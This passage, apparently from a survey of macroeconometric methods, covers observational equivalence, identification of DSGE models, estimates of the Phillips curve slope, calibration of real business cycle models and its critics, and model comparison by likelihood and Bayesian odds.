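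Model A is easier to refute than this suggests. Within a single regime, its second coefficient must equal −g times the first. An economist who found a coefficient of +0.1 on last quarter's money while g was 0.8 could reject model A and keep model B, which allows any value. But a supporter of model A could reply that last quarter's surprise still affects output now. If that effect is 0.5, the coefficients on money this quarter, last quarter and two quarters ago become 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. Sargent proved that, in this looser version, some model with enough past surprises fits exactly as well as one in which past money matters directly, for any two series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether theory limits how long a surprise can affect output. Bennett McCallum disputed the equivalence in *On the observational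 inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models* (1979), and Sargent replied in the same issue.

Salih Neftci and Sargent found a change of regime in postwar American data on money and output, with the Federal Reserve's behaviour shifting in 1965. They then tested whether each type of equation had stayed the same. If the equation in which all money matters had been stable, the probability of a shift as large as the one they measured would have been 0.2 percent. For the equation with surprises, it was 6.2 percent. For 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, the probabilities were 0.8 and 7.6 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, these tests reject only the equation in which all money matters, but the surprise equation passed narrowly both times. The comparison also assumes that nothing else about the economy changed, which is hard to believe of 1929. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary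 and unspectacular".

### Deliberate experiments

If only changes of policy can separate two models, a central bank could change its policy on purpose to find out which is right. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, calculated what it would gain. They fitted two small models to American data from 1948 to early 1963:

Samuelson–Solow: Uₜ = 0.0023 + 0.797Uₜ₋₁ − 0.276πₜ

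Lucas: Uₜ = 0.0007 + 0.847Uₜ₋₁ − 0.249(πₜ − vₜ₋₁)

U is unemployment relative to its natural rate, π is quarterly inflation, and v is the inflation rate that the government planned and the public expected. Each equation also has a shock, with a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points in the Samuelson–Solow model and 0.55 in the Lucas model, so the two fit almost equally well. This is to be expected if planned inflation barely changes, because v is then nearly constant and the equations have almost the same form. Yet in the Samuelson–Solow model, permanently raising annual inflation by 4 points reduces unemployment by about 1.4 points in the long run. In the Lucas model it does not reduce unemployment at all, and the best policy is to plan for zero inflation.

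Cogley and colleagues simulated a policymaker who assigns a probability to each model and revises these probabilities every quarter by Bayes' rule. They counted the quarters until the probability of the true model reached 0.99. The table gives the median wait when unemployment starts at its natural rate. The policymaker learns from events in every case, but only in the third column chooses inflation partly in order to learn.

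| True model | Initial probability on it | Wait with deliberate experiments | Wait without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 1% | 247 quarters | 267 quarters |
| Samuelson–Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |

Experiments shortened the wait by about 10 percent on average. They helped so little because a policymaker who gives the Samuelson–Solow model any real weight already varies inflation in response to unemployment, and random shocks to inflation supply more evidence. A policymaker nearly certain of the Lucas model keeps planned inflation close to zero, so new evidence comes only from the shocks. If that belief is wrong, correcting it takes a median of more than sixty years.

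Lucas and Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, both opposed experimenting on a real economy to improve economists' estimates, and these results give them some support. The gains were larger, though, when the policymaker cared as much about inflation as about unemployment, because such a policymaker varies inflation less when not experimenting. The waits are also optimistic, because the simulated policymaker, unlike an actual central bank, knows every coefficient and knows that one of the two models is exactly right.

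### Identification in DSGE models

Larger models have more parameters, which can offset one another in more ways. One common way to estimate a DSGE model is to choose the parameters that bring its impulse responses as close as possible to those from a VAR. Canova and Sala (2005), in *Back to square one*, found that quite different parameter values often bring the two sets of responses almost equally close, so small errors in the VAR can move the estimates a long way. They concluded that the estimates are biased, that the usual measures of statistical significance are unreliable, and that researchers may pick a false model as a result.

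A flat region found by computer could come from the model, the method or the sample. Komunjer and Ng (2009), in *Dynamic Identification of DSGE Models*, worked out conditions that depend on the model alone. They treat two sets of parameter values as equivalent if both imply the same variances and correlations at every distance in time. Equivalence arises partly because nobody observes the shocks. A productivity shock that is twice as large but has half the effect per unit produces the same data. Komunjer and Ng proved that, under fairly general assumptions, all equivalent versions of a model are related by this kind of relabelling. A modeller can therefore check whether any small change in the parameters, combined with some relabelling, leaves the model's solution unchanged. If none does, the parameters are identified.

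The check needs only the model's equations, so a modeller can run it before collecting any data. But it covers only nearby parameter values, so a model can pass even if a very different set of values would predict the same data.

Komunjer and Ng (2011), in the *Supplement to “Dynamic Identification of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models”*, tested whether the Smets–Wouters model is identified. The model has 41 parameters. Relabelling its seven shocks adds 49 unknowns, and relabelling the 16 variables that carry its history forward adds 256. Identification therefore requires 346 independent equations, but Komunjer and Ng found only 341. The exact shortfall depends on how small a number the computer treats as zero, but they found a shortfall at every setting they tried. Smets and Wouters had fixed five parameters in advance, but Komunjer and Ng found that fixing those five was not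 enough to identify the model.

The failure is less serious than it sounds, because this calculation ignores the data's averages. Average hours worked and average inflation identify two of the parameters directly. Once those two are known, three of the values that Smets and Wouters fixed are enough to identify the rest. Two of these three describe how sharply demand reacts when a firm's price or a worker's wage moves away from the average, and they play the same role as customers' price sensitivity in Galí's model. An estimate of how often firms reprice therefore depends on a number the modellers supplied.

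Most modellers estimate DSGE models with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs about each parameter. This makes the problem harder to see, because the method returns a definite figure for the share of firms that reprice even if the data contain information about κ but not about its components. The prior then determines how much of κ the method attributes to repricing. Weak identification may also help explain why centuries of data simulated from a DSGE model gave such poor estimates of its parameters in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*.

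### The slope of the Phillips curve

Economists have put more effort into estimating the slope of the Phillips curve than almost any other number in macroeconomics, partly because it determines how much output a central bank must give up to reduce inflation. Furlanetto and Lepetit (2024), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, start from a version in which past inflation also matters:

πₜ = γπₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)Eₜπₜ₊₁ + κ(yₜ − y*ₜ) + uₜ

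Economists cannot observe expected inflation or potential output, y*, so they have to use a proxy for each. The supply shock u, such as an oil shortage, also moves inflation and output at the same time.

Good monetary policy makes rival models harder to tell apart. Suppose inflation equals 0.2 times the output gap plus a supply shock, and the central bank offsets every change in demand, so that only supply shocks remain. When a shock adds a point to inflation, the bank accepts a 1 percent fall in output, and inflation ends up at 0.8. When a shock subtracts a point, output rises by 1 percent and inflation is −0.8. An economist who plots these outcomes finds a line with a slope of −0.8, although the true slope is +0.2. A weak or negative correlation between inflation and output could therefore mean that the Phillips curve is flat, or that the curve is intact and the central bank is responding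 well to shocks.

That matters for the decades before 2020, when the correlation between inflation and slack in the United States almost disappeared and many economists inferred that the Phillips curve had flattened. Furlanetto and Lepetit reviewed studies that try to correct for these problems and found a much smaller decline. The median estimate of the slope fell by half around 1990, but the estimates are so uncertain that several studies could not rule out no change.

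The standard correction uses instruments. An instrument is a variable that shifts expected inflation or output but has no other connection with inflation, like the Brazilian frost in the coffee market. Economists mostly used past values of macroeconomic variables, which are weak instruments because they predict little about future inflation beyond what current inflation already reveals. In *Empirical Evidence on Inflation Expectations in the New Keynesian Phillips Curve*, Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock (2014) showed that, with such instruments, seemingly harmless changes to the equation produce very different results. They judged that the literature "has reached a limit on how much can be learned" from national time series. Atsushi Inoue, Barbara Rossi and Yiru Wang disagreed in 2022, using a method that lets the slope drift over time and passes several tests for weak instruments.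 They estimated the slope at −0.6 in 1974 and −0.25 in 2007, but the uncertainty range around each estimate included the other.

The recent slope estimates that Furlanetto and Lepetit collected run from 0 to −0.6, in points of inflation per point of unemployment. Some of this spread comes from differences in what the studies measure. If slack fades by 10 percent a quarter and the true slope is −0.05, a study that controls for the inflation people expect next quarter should find −0.05. A study that controls for inflation expected a year ahead should find about −0.17, because its estimate also includes the effect of slack over the next three quarters. A study that controls for long-run expectations should find −0.5. Economists who agree about how the economy works could therefore report slopes that differ by a factor of ten.

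### Surveys, firms and states

Economists have responded by looking for evidence outside the national time series, such as surveys of expected inflation. Coibion and co-authors (2017) argued that using these surveys resolves several puzzles that arise when economists assume rational expectations and full information.

A survey can also separate models A and B, but only if people's forecasts depart from the simple rule. If everyone always expects 0.8 times last quarter's money, the survey reproduces a series the economist already has. But if people expected 7 and money came in at 9, the surprise in model A is 2, and output should be 1 percent higher instead of 0.5. The economist must assume that respondents act on their answers and that the survey reached the right people, since households, professional forecasters and the managers who set prices often expect different things.

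Records from individual firms can help separate the parts of κ. In a 2023 study, Luca Gagliardone and co-authors used the costs and prices of Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2019. They found that firms pass cost changes into prices fairly quickly, but that costs respond little to the output gap. This evidence suggests that the Phillips curve is flat mainly because costs hardly move in a boom, rather than because prices are very sticky. The two explanations would look the same in national data on inflation and output.

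Other researchers compare regions of one country. American states share a central bank, so if unemployment rises by 3 points in Texas and 1 point in Ohio, the Federal Reserve's reaction is the same for both. Any change in national inflation expectations is also shared. Researchers remove these shared influences by including a separate constant for each period, called a time fixed effect. If inflation falls by 0.4 points more in Texas than in Ohio, the slope is −0.2.

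In 2022, Joe Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson applied this approach to US states, using price data that begin in 1978. They used a two-region model to work out that the relevant prices are those of goods and services sold only locally, such as haircuts. A car costs much the same in every state, so its price reacts little to local unemployment. A researcher who uses overall inflation should therefore divide the slope by the share of spending that goes to local items. If that share is 60 percent, a slope of −0.2 becomes −0.33.

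The estimates by Hazell and co-authors implied a flat Phillips curve. Furlanetto and Lepetit report a slope of −0.055 for 1991 to 2018, but it applies to the sum of current and future unemployment, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. The slope was half as steep after 1990 as before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hazell and co-authors concluded that the curve was already flat in the early 1980s, and that inflation fell under Volcker mainly because people came to expect a different monetary policy in the long run.

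Comparing states also requires assumptions, including that the slope is the same everywhere. Fabio Canova showed in 2024 that if the slope varies across states, the variation enters the error term and is correlated with unemployment, and the instruments fail as well. The time fixed effects also remove everything that states share, including national expectations, so the state data contain no direct evidence on how those expectations moved. Hazell and co-authors' account of the Volcker years is therefore partly an argument by elimination. If the slope is small, unemployment cannot explain most of the fall in inflation, and a change in long-run expectations is the leading remaining explanation.

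## Calibration: matching chosen facts instead of testing

Statistical tests reject every macroeconomic model if the sample is long enough, and national data are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. Kydland and Prescott avoided both problems when they built the first real business cycle (RBC) model in 1982. They took most of its parameters from outside evidence and did not treat it as a hypothesis to test. This method, calibration, spread through academic macroeconomics along with RBC models.

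### The procedure

Kydland and Prescott's *The Computational Experiment* (1994), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1996, sets out the method in steps. The economist starts with a quantitative question. Theirs was how much the postwar American economy would have fluctuated if changes in technology had been the only disturbance. The economist then chooses a theory that has given reliable answers to related questions. They chose the neoclassical growth model, developed to explain long-run growth. Next, the economist builds a model with only as much detail as the question needs. A study of how an ageing population affects saving needs households of different ages, but Kydland and Prescott judged that their question did not.

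The basic RBC model has a single representative household and three equations for production:

Yₜ = AₜKₜ^θHₜ^(1−θ)

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Kₜ + Iₜ

ln Aₜ = ρ ln Aₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Output Y depends on technology A, capital K and hours worked H. A fraction δ of the capital wears out each quarter, and investment I replaces it or adds to the stock. A technology shock ε fades at a rate that depends on ρ. The household chooses how much to consume, C, and how much to work. Its utility each quarter is ln C + ψ ln(1 − H), where 1 − H is leisure, and it gives next quarter's utility a weight of β relative to this quarter's.

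The economist now calibrates the parameters. If workers receive 64 percent of national income, θ is 0.36, because in a competitive economy each input earns its share in production. If about 10 percent of capital wears out each year, δ is 0.025 per quarter. If capital earns 4 percent a year, β is about 0.99. These three values imply that the capital stock is worth about 2.6 years of output and that investment takes 26 percent of output, which the economist can check against the national accounts. If people spend 30 percent of their available time working, ψ has to be about 2, since a household that valued leisure more would work less. None of these numbers comes from how the economy behaves in booms or recessions. Only ρ and the size of the shocks come from quarterly movements in measured productivity.

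Finally, the economist runs the model on a computer, which draws random shocks, works out what the household does each quarter and produces artificial series as long as the actual ones. To remove long-run growth from both sets of series in the same way, RBC economists usually fit a smooth trend to each series. They choose the trend that minimises the sum of squared gaps between trend and data, plus 1,600 times the sum of squared changes in the trend's slope. They then compare a few moments of the deviations from trend, especially their standard deviations.

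*Technology shocks and the business cycle* (Eichenbaum, 1991) reports such a comparison for a popular version of the model, by Gary Hansen and Richard Rogerson, in which people either work a fixed shift or do not work at all. Government purchases also vary at random. The parameters are statistical estimates but are close to the usual calibrated values, with θ at 0.35 and δ at 0.021. The estimate of ρ is 0.986, so half of a technology shock remains after twelve years, and a typical shock is 0.9 percent. The table compares the model with American data from 1955 to 1984, with standard errors in brackets. The American figure for output is inferred from Eichenbaum's other results.

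| Standard deviation | United States | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Output (percent) | about 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hours worked (percent) | 1.7 (0.2) | 1.3 (0.5) |
| Consumption, relative to output | 0.44 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.24) |
| Investment, relative to output | 2.22 (0.07) | 2.65 (0.59) |
| Government purchases, relative to output | 1.15 (0.20) | 1.09 (0.35) |
| Hours, relative to output per hour | 1.22 (0.12) | 1.05 (0.46) |

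Investment is about five times as volatile as consumption in both columns. With technology shocks alone, the variance of output in the model is 78 percent of that of US output. This is a good match for a model with no money, sticky prices or involuntary unemployment, and the result surprised the model's inventors. Prescott (1986), in *Theory Ahead of Business Cycle Measurement*, recalled being sure that the model could not produce business cycles without including payments and credit.

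### The defence

Kydland and Prescott compare a model with a thermometer. The maker marks 0 where the mercury stands in iced water and 100 where it stands in boiling water. According to theory, mercury expands almost evenly between those points, so the thermometer can measure unknown temperatures. Similarly, an economist adjusts a model until it gives roughly the right answers to questions with known answers, then uses it to answer a new one. Kydland (2005) repeated the comparison in a Nobel lecture and named the economy's long-run behaviour as one source of known answers.

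Kydland and Prescott thought it pointless to test a model as if it might be literally true. "All models are necessarily abstractions and therefore false", they wrote. They judged a model by whether it gave a trustworthy answer to the question being asked, and a model that is reliable for one question may be useless for another. They had little confidence, for instance, in using their own framework to judge how a central bank should stabilise the economy.

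They also opposed searching for the parameter values that fit the data best. An economist estimating how much of the business cycle technology explains would bias the answer upward by picking parameters to maximise that share. They followed this rule even when it made their results less impressive. Their standard model attributed 55 percent of the variance of output to technology. A version in which people who have worked hard recently value leisure more raised the figure to nearly 70 percent, but they kept the lower estimate until there was more support for that assumption.

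Kydland and Prescott argued that a model's failure to match a moment can even support its answer. Hours and output per hour move almost perfectly together in their model but are nearly uncorrelated in American data. Bennett McCallum had treated this as a serious flaw. Kydland and Prescott replied that they attributed only about 70 percent of fluctuations to technology, and that the remaining shocks would push hours and output per hour in opposite directions, because extra workers share the same machines.

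The arithmetic roughly supports them. Suppose technology shocks raise hours and productivity equally, while any other shock that raises hours by 1 percent lowers productivity by 0.36 percent, as the production function implies. Hours and productivity are then uncorrelated if technology shocks cause a little under four-fifths of the variance of output. But this assumes that productivity falls when other shocks raise hours, which many critics doubted.

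The thermometer comparison also has a weakness. A thermometer maker can check the readings between 0 and 100 against other instruments. The known points of an RBC model are averages over decades, while the question is about changes from quarter to quarter. Knowing that people spend 30 percent of their time working over the long run does not tell us how much more they will work in a quarter when wages are unusually high. Aiyagari, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, argued in 1994 that most estimates of technology's contribution obtained this way, whether large or small, lacked corroborating evidence.

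### What household studies can supply

Kydland and Prescott wanted to take parameters from studies of large numbers of people. Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, questioned whether microeconomists had estimates that macroeconomists could simply borrow.

The response of work to wages is the clearest example. In the basic model, the share of time that people work determines both ψ and this response. A household that works 30 percent of its time works about 2.3 percent more when its wage temporarily rises by 1 percent and its consumption stays the same. Most studies of working men find an increase of less than half a percent.

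The calibrated figure also depends on what counts as available time. A person who works 35 hours a week works 21 percent of the 168 hours in a week, but 35 percent of the 100 hours left after sleep and personal care. The first share implies that hours rise by 3.8 percent for each 1 percent rise in the wage, and the second implies 1.9 percent. Kydland and Prescott defended leaving out sleep and personal care, as Gilbert Ghez and Gary Becker had done in a study of how people use their time. Leaving them out may be sensible for measuring leisure, but it is an odd reason to halve the response of work to wages.

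RBC economists explained the gap by pointing out that only about a third of the quarterly variation in American hours comes from changes in hours per worker. The rest comes from changes in the number of people working, so a study of men who already have jobs would miss most of the variation. In the Hansen–Rogerson version of the model, total hours respond very strongly to wages, however small each worker's response is. The household studies therefore do not contradict the model, but economists can no longer use them to calibrate it.

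Chetty, Guren and colleagues (2011), in *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference Between Micro and Macro Elasticities?*, checked this answer against studies of how many people start or stop working when their pay or taxes change. The responses were far smaller than macroeconomists need to explain the swings in total hours over the business cycle.

The result depended considerably on the assumption about work. The 55 percent estimate came from a model in which only hours per worker vary. When Gary Hansen assumed that only the number of workers varies, the model economy fluctuated as much as the actual one. Kydland and Prescott thought both assumptions too extreme. In 1991 they let both hours per worker and the number of workers vary, and calibrated the cost of moving people in and out of work so that each accounted for its actual share of the variation in total hours. This gave an estimate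 of 70 percent. They called the estimate robust because it had changed little when other economists added features such as fixed wage contracts and households of different ages.

Hansen and Heckman recommended that calibrators routinely report how uncertain their parameters are and how much the results change with the specification. They also suggested that calibration could show microeconomists which parameters were worth measuring better. Kydland and Prescott partly agreed, writing that if plausible values of a parameter lead to very different answers, economists must measure it more accurately before they can trust the model.

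### Where the productivity shocks come from

In *Some Skeptical Observations on Real Business Cycle Theory* (1986), Lawrence Summers pointed out that a bad theory can match many facts, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did for centuries. He challenged several of the RBC parameter values and asked why RBC economists paid so little attention to prices. He also asked what the technology shocks were, arguing that if technology caused the postwar recessions, there should be an identifiable setback behind each.

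Prescott (1986), in *Response to a Skeptic*, answered that the theory did not need large setbacks. A small random shock every quarter is enough, because the shocks last and sometimes accumulate in one direction by chance. Statisticians had known since the 1920s that sums of small random shocks can look like business cycles. Prescott also narrowed the claim, saying that technology accounted for more than half of postwar fluctuations, with a best estimate near 75 percent, and that the theory did not explain the Great Depression.

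On prices, Prescott replied that the model contains wages and the return on capital and that both behave much as they do in the data. Summers had also objected that the model's interest rate was about 4 percent, while Treasury bills had paid about 1 percent after inflation. A rate of 1 percent would imply a capital stock worth 3.3 years of output instead of 2.6. This objection was one of Summers's weaker points, because the rate in a growth model is the return on capital, which is riskier than Treasury bills and pays more.

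The dispute over technology shocks was harder to settle, because measured productivity also falls when firms keep idle staff in a recession. Eichenbaum describes two warning signs that measured productivity reflects more than technology. Robert Hall found that its growth was correlated with military spending, and Charles Evans found that its growth was highly correlated with measures of the money supply. Neither military spending nor the money supply should have much connection with new technology in the same quarter.

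Craig Burnside, Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo then changed one assumption in the Hansen–Rogerson model. Firms had to choose employment before they knew the quarter's shocks, and then adjusted by varying how hard staff worked. In this version, a 1 percent rise in government spending raises measured productivity by about 0.1 percent even though technology is constant. The estimated variance of technology shocks fell by about 60 percent, and the share of output fluctuations they explain fell by 30 to 60 percent, depending on the period. The model also reproduced the lack of correlation between hours and productivity, so that fact does not support only Kydland and Prescott's explanation.

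King and Rebelo (2000), in *Resuscitating Real Business Cycles*, conceded much of this. The basic model needs large shocks, and measured productivity supplies them only if technology often declines. They changed the model so that firms run their machines for longer when productivity is high, which amplifies small shocks enough that technology never has to decline. But an economist who accepts that machine use varies, and has no reliable record of it, must use the model to infer the technology shocks, so the shocks are no longer independent evidence for the model.

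### Standard errors and measures of fit

Calibrators usually reported a single number for the share of output variance that a model explained. Eichenbaum pointed out that this number depends on estimates and should therefore have a standard error. For the Hansen–Rogerson model, the share was 78 percent and its standard error was 64 percentage points. The data were consistent with a share as low as 5 percent or as high as 200 percent.

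Almost all of this uncertainty came from the technology shocks, especially ρ. The estimate of ρ was 0.986 for the full period, but 0.86 and 0.88 when the researchers split the sample at the end of 1969, around the time productivity growth slowed. Half of a shock fades in little more than a year if ρ is 0.86, compared with twelve years if it is 0.986. Treating the whole period as one regime makes the slowdown look like a run of bad shocks that faded very slowly.

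Other econometricians looked for ways to judge a calibrated model without assuming it was true. In 1991, Allan Gregory and Gregor Smith proposed simulating the model many times to see how often it produces a moment as extreme as the actual one. If consumption is at least as volatile as America's in 30 of 1,000 simulated histories, the probability is 3 percent. Canova, in *Statistical Inference in Calibrated Models*, also let the parameters vary over a reasonable range, so that the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about their values as well as random shocks. Kydland and Prescott accepted part of this approach, recommending that researchers compare actual moments with the spread of simulated ones but leaving them to decide how large a gap was worrying.

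In *Measures of Fit for Calibrated Models*, first published in 1993, Mark Watson adds an error to each series in the model, just large enough for the model plus error to match the variances and correlations of the data exactly. He uses the size of the error to measure fit, and does not test whether chance could explain the gap. The required size depends on how closely the model's output follows actual output over time, which the moments do not show. When output has a standard deviation of 1.7 percent in the model and 1.9 percent in the data, the error's variance could be as small as 1 percent of the actual variance if the two series always move together, but has to be 180 percent if they are unrelated.

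Watson reports the smallest error that could reconcile the model with the data. When the errors had to reconcile the correlations as well as the volatilities, they still amounted to 40 to 60 percent of the variance of postwar American data at business-cycle frequencies. A model can therefore come close on a few volatilities and still miss about half of the variation in the data.

In actual economies, current output, consumption and hours help predict their own future changes, because recoveries tend to follow recessions. Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford found that these forecastable movements in output had about one hundred times the variance that a standard RBC model predicts. Most RBC papers had not included this variance in their comparisons.

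Sims also defended formal statistics in the 1996 debate. In Sims's account, scientific theories compress data while losing as little information as possible, as Kepler's ellipses compressed Tycho Brahe's long records of the planets. One false theory can do this better than another. On this view, because every macroeconomic model is false, economists should measure how much information each one loses.

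### Seventy moments and 4,683 men

Kydland and Prescott themselves described a case in which two calibrated models agreed on the facts and disagreed about policy. In a model by Ayşe İmrohoroğlu, people hold money to protect themselves against losing income. She found that a model in which people hold money only to make purchases, if calibrated to data from her model economy, would grossly underestimate the cost of inflation. Kydland and Prescott called the result "surprising and bothersome".

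Cheng and Toda (2026), in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, measured how large the problem can be in a standard modern application, household earnings. Many macroeconomic models now include households that cannot fully insure against losing income and therefore save as a precaution. How much they save depends on the risks they face, so modellers need a statistical description of how earnings rise and fall.

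Cheng and Toda used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that follows the same people for years. Their sample has 28,422 observations of 4,683 men aged 30 to 60, with earnings reported for every second year from 1996 to 2022. After removing the effects of age, education and calendar year, they described the rest as the sum of a permanent difference between people, a persistent part that fades slowly and a temporary shock.

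They compared four models of the persistent part. In the Gaussian model, shocks follow the normal bell curve. In the mixture model, most shocks are small but a few are very large. In the scarring model, people sometimes suffer a loss, such as a spell without work, and part of it keeps reducing their pay for years. In the variable-risk model, shocks are larger for people whose earnings are far from their usual level.

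A purely Gaussian model cannot reproduce some features of the data. After earnings had fallen by half or more, the next change was upward 79 percent of the time, but after they had at least doubled, the next change was downward only 60 percent of the time. Yet Cheng and Toda proved that all four models can imply exactly the same variances and correlations of earnings over time, so matching those moments cannot distinguish between them.

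Cheng and Toda therefore calibrated each model to 70 moments. These included the spread and asymmetry of earnings changes, the frequency of extreme changes, how far earnings move back on average after a large gain or loss, and the distribution of earnings at different ages. They fixed the targets and weights before computing any results, so that they could not choose them to suit a conclusion. They also estimated each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the men's complete earnings histories most probable. In the main comparison, every model allows temporary shocks that are usually tiny and occasionally huge.

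The calibrations reduced the weighted sum of squared gaps between model and targets by 78 to 87 percent compared with the likelihood estimates, so the typical gap shrank by more than half. They also closely matched the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings and of changes in earnings. They still missed some targets by more than chance would explain. For example, all four overpredicted how much people's earnings recover in the two years after a large fall.

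The calibrated versions did much worse on the complete histories. Each model's likelihood version made a typical man's history 20 to 35 percent more probable than its calibrated version did. Even the best of the calibrated versions did worse than the weakest likelihood version, the Gaussian model.

Cheng and Toda then put each earnings model into the same simple saving problem. Households earn 2 percent interest on their savings, receive a small transfer every year and cannot borrow. The table shows average savings in years of average earnings. The last row covers every calibration they tried that fit the 70 targets almost as well as the best one, with a tolerance about equal to missing each target by one standard error.

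| | Gaussian | Mixture | Scarring | Variable-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the 70 targets, calibrated | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Log likelihood, estimated by likelihood (higher is better) | −13,694 | −12,850 | −13,038 | −12,765 |
| Savings, estimated by likelihood | 4.8 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| Savings, calibrated | 1.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Savings, similarly good calibrations | 1.4–3.6 | 2.2–8.2 | 2.9–7.2 | 3.1–9.3 |

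Two economists could use the same model, data and targets and fit the targets about equally well, yet one could conclude that households save 3.1 years' earnings and the other 9.3. The actual range may be wider, because these figures come only from the calibrations that Cheng and Toda evaluated. An earlier calibration, to 18 moments of earnings changes alone, raised savings in the mixture and scarring models to more than twice those of their likelihood versions, instead of lowering them.

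The value of insurance is just as uncertain. A household that starts with no savings would give up about 6 percent of its consumption to eliminate earnings risk in the calibrated Gaussian model, and 38 percent in the calibrated variable-risk model. A government deciding how generous unemployment benefits should be would want to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Ranking the models by matched moments also gives a different order from ranking them by likelihood. The scarring model comes closest to the 70 targets, just ahead of the mixture model, but has the third-best likelihood. A different list of targets could change the order again.

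A follower of Kydland and Prescott could object that they advised against searching for the best-fitting parameters and took their own from long-run averages, not from 70 targets. The results are therefore stronger evidence against later practice than against the original method. But a handful of averages restricts a model even less than 70 moments do, so the original method depends more on the theory being right.

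The results also don't show that the likelihood picks the right model. All four models are false, and even with the better temporary shocks they produce fewer extreme changes in earnings than the survey contains. The likelihood barely separates the two leading models. The variable-risk model ranks above the mixture model, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if they were equally good. The variable-risk model implies savings of 10.5 years' earnings, and the mixture model implies 7.4.

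Results from likelihood estimation also depend on an auxiliary assumption. When Cheng and Toda required temporary shocks to follow a bell curve, the other three models implied 16 to 44 percent less saving than the Gaussian model, instead of 16 to 119 percent more. The likelihood clearly favours the heavier-tailed shocks, so this reversal is less troubling than the spread among calibrations. But some of the temporary shocks are probably errors in survey responses, and Cheng and Toda's saving problem treats them all as actual risk.

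Their evidence concerns individual earnings, not whole economies, so the factor of three may not carry over to an RBC or New Keynesian model. A macroeconomist who calibrates one of those models can check it against only one national history, rather than the histories of 4,683 people, and so has less evidence to distinguish between calibrations that hit the same targets.

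## Fit: ranking models by likelihood and Bayesian odds

Calibrators choose which facts to compare a model with. But a model with a full set of shocks implies a probability for every possible history of the economy, so economists can instead calculate the probability it implies for the actual history. This probability is called the likelihood. In the 1996 debate, Sims recommended measuring how much information each false theory loses, which is close to ranking models by likelihood.

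### Likelihood, marginal likelihood and odds

An economist calculates the likelihood one quarter at a time. Suppose that a model, given the data up to last quarter, predicts inflation of 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. If inflation turns out to be 4 percent, the model gave that outcome a probability density of 0.24. A rival that predicted 4 percent with the same standard deviation gave it 0.40. The likelihood is the product of these densities over all T quarters:

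p(Y | θ, M) = p(y₁ | θ, M) × p(y₂ | y₁, θ, M) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, θ, M)

Here Y is the data, M is the model and θ is its parameter values. Economists usually report the logarithm. A lead of one log point means the data are 2.7 times as probable under one model as under the other, and a lead of ten means they are 22,000 times as probable.

Economists have to estimate θ. If they choose the values that make the data most probable, adding a parameter can never worsen the fit, even if the parameter corresponds to nothing in the economy. The marginal likelihood deals with this by averaging over parameter values:

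p(Y | M) = ∫ p(Y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The weights p(θ | M) are the prior, which describes what the economist believed about the parameters before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood now penalizes an extra parameter, because some of the prior weight goes to values that fit badly. It also equals the product of the model's one-quarter-ahead forecast densities when the economist updates beliefs about the parameters every quarter, so it measures how well the model forecasts one quarter ahead.

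Bayes' rule turns marginal likelihoods into posterior odds, which state how much more probable one model is than another after the economist has seen the data:

P(M₁ | Y) / P(M₂ | Y) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [p(Y | M₁) / p(Y | M₂)]

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. If it is 20, someone who thought the two models equally likely should now favour M₁ by 20 to 1, while someone who began at 50 to 1 against M₁ should still be 2.5 to 1 against it.

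### What the odds rank when every model is false

Bayes' rule assumes that one of the models is true. If all of them are false, the odds still settle on the closest one, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler distance:

D(p, q) = average of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

Here p is the process that generates the data, q is the model, and the average is over outcomes generated by p. Nobody knows p, but it cancels when an economist compares two models. On average, the closer model's log-likelihood lead grows each quarter by the difference between the two models' distances from p.

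Suppose that inflation actually averages 3 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently each quarter. Model A has the right average but a standard deviation of 3. Model B has the right standard deviation but an average of 2.2 percent. Their distances from the true distribution are 0.128 and 0.080, so model B gains an average of about 0.048 log points on model A each quarter. After 100 quarters, the odds in favour of model B are typically about 120 to 1, and after 318 quarters almost 4 million to 1. Both models are false, but model A would be more useful to a central bank that wanted to know average inflation.

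Spanos (2010) objects that choosing within a fixed family of models "assumes away the problem of model validation". In the example, an economist who looked at the forecast errors would notice that model B's errors average 0.8 points and model A's are smaller than they should be. The odds show neither fact, only which model did better.

### How priors change the ranking

Odds between models depend on the prior much more than estimates do. Suppose that one model fixes a coefficient at zero and another lets the data determine it, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The estimate turns out to be two standard errors from zero, so a conventional test would just reject zero at the 5 percent level. If s is the spread of the prior in standard errors, the Bayes factor in favour of the free coefficient is

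(1 + s²)^(−1/2) × exp[2s² / (1 + s²)]

| Spread of the prior, in standard errors | Odds in favour of the free coefficient | Revised estimate of the coefficient, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.72 to 1 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 1 | 2.00 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 changes the estimate by 1 percent but the odds by a factor of ten. The wider prior puts most of its weight on coefficients dozens of standard errors from zero, which the data rule out, so the larger model's average likelihood is low. An economist who chooses a wide prior to be open-minded therefore biases the comparison towards the smaller model. More data would eventually outweigh this penalty if the coefficient is not zero, but macroeconomists have little data.

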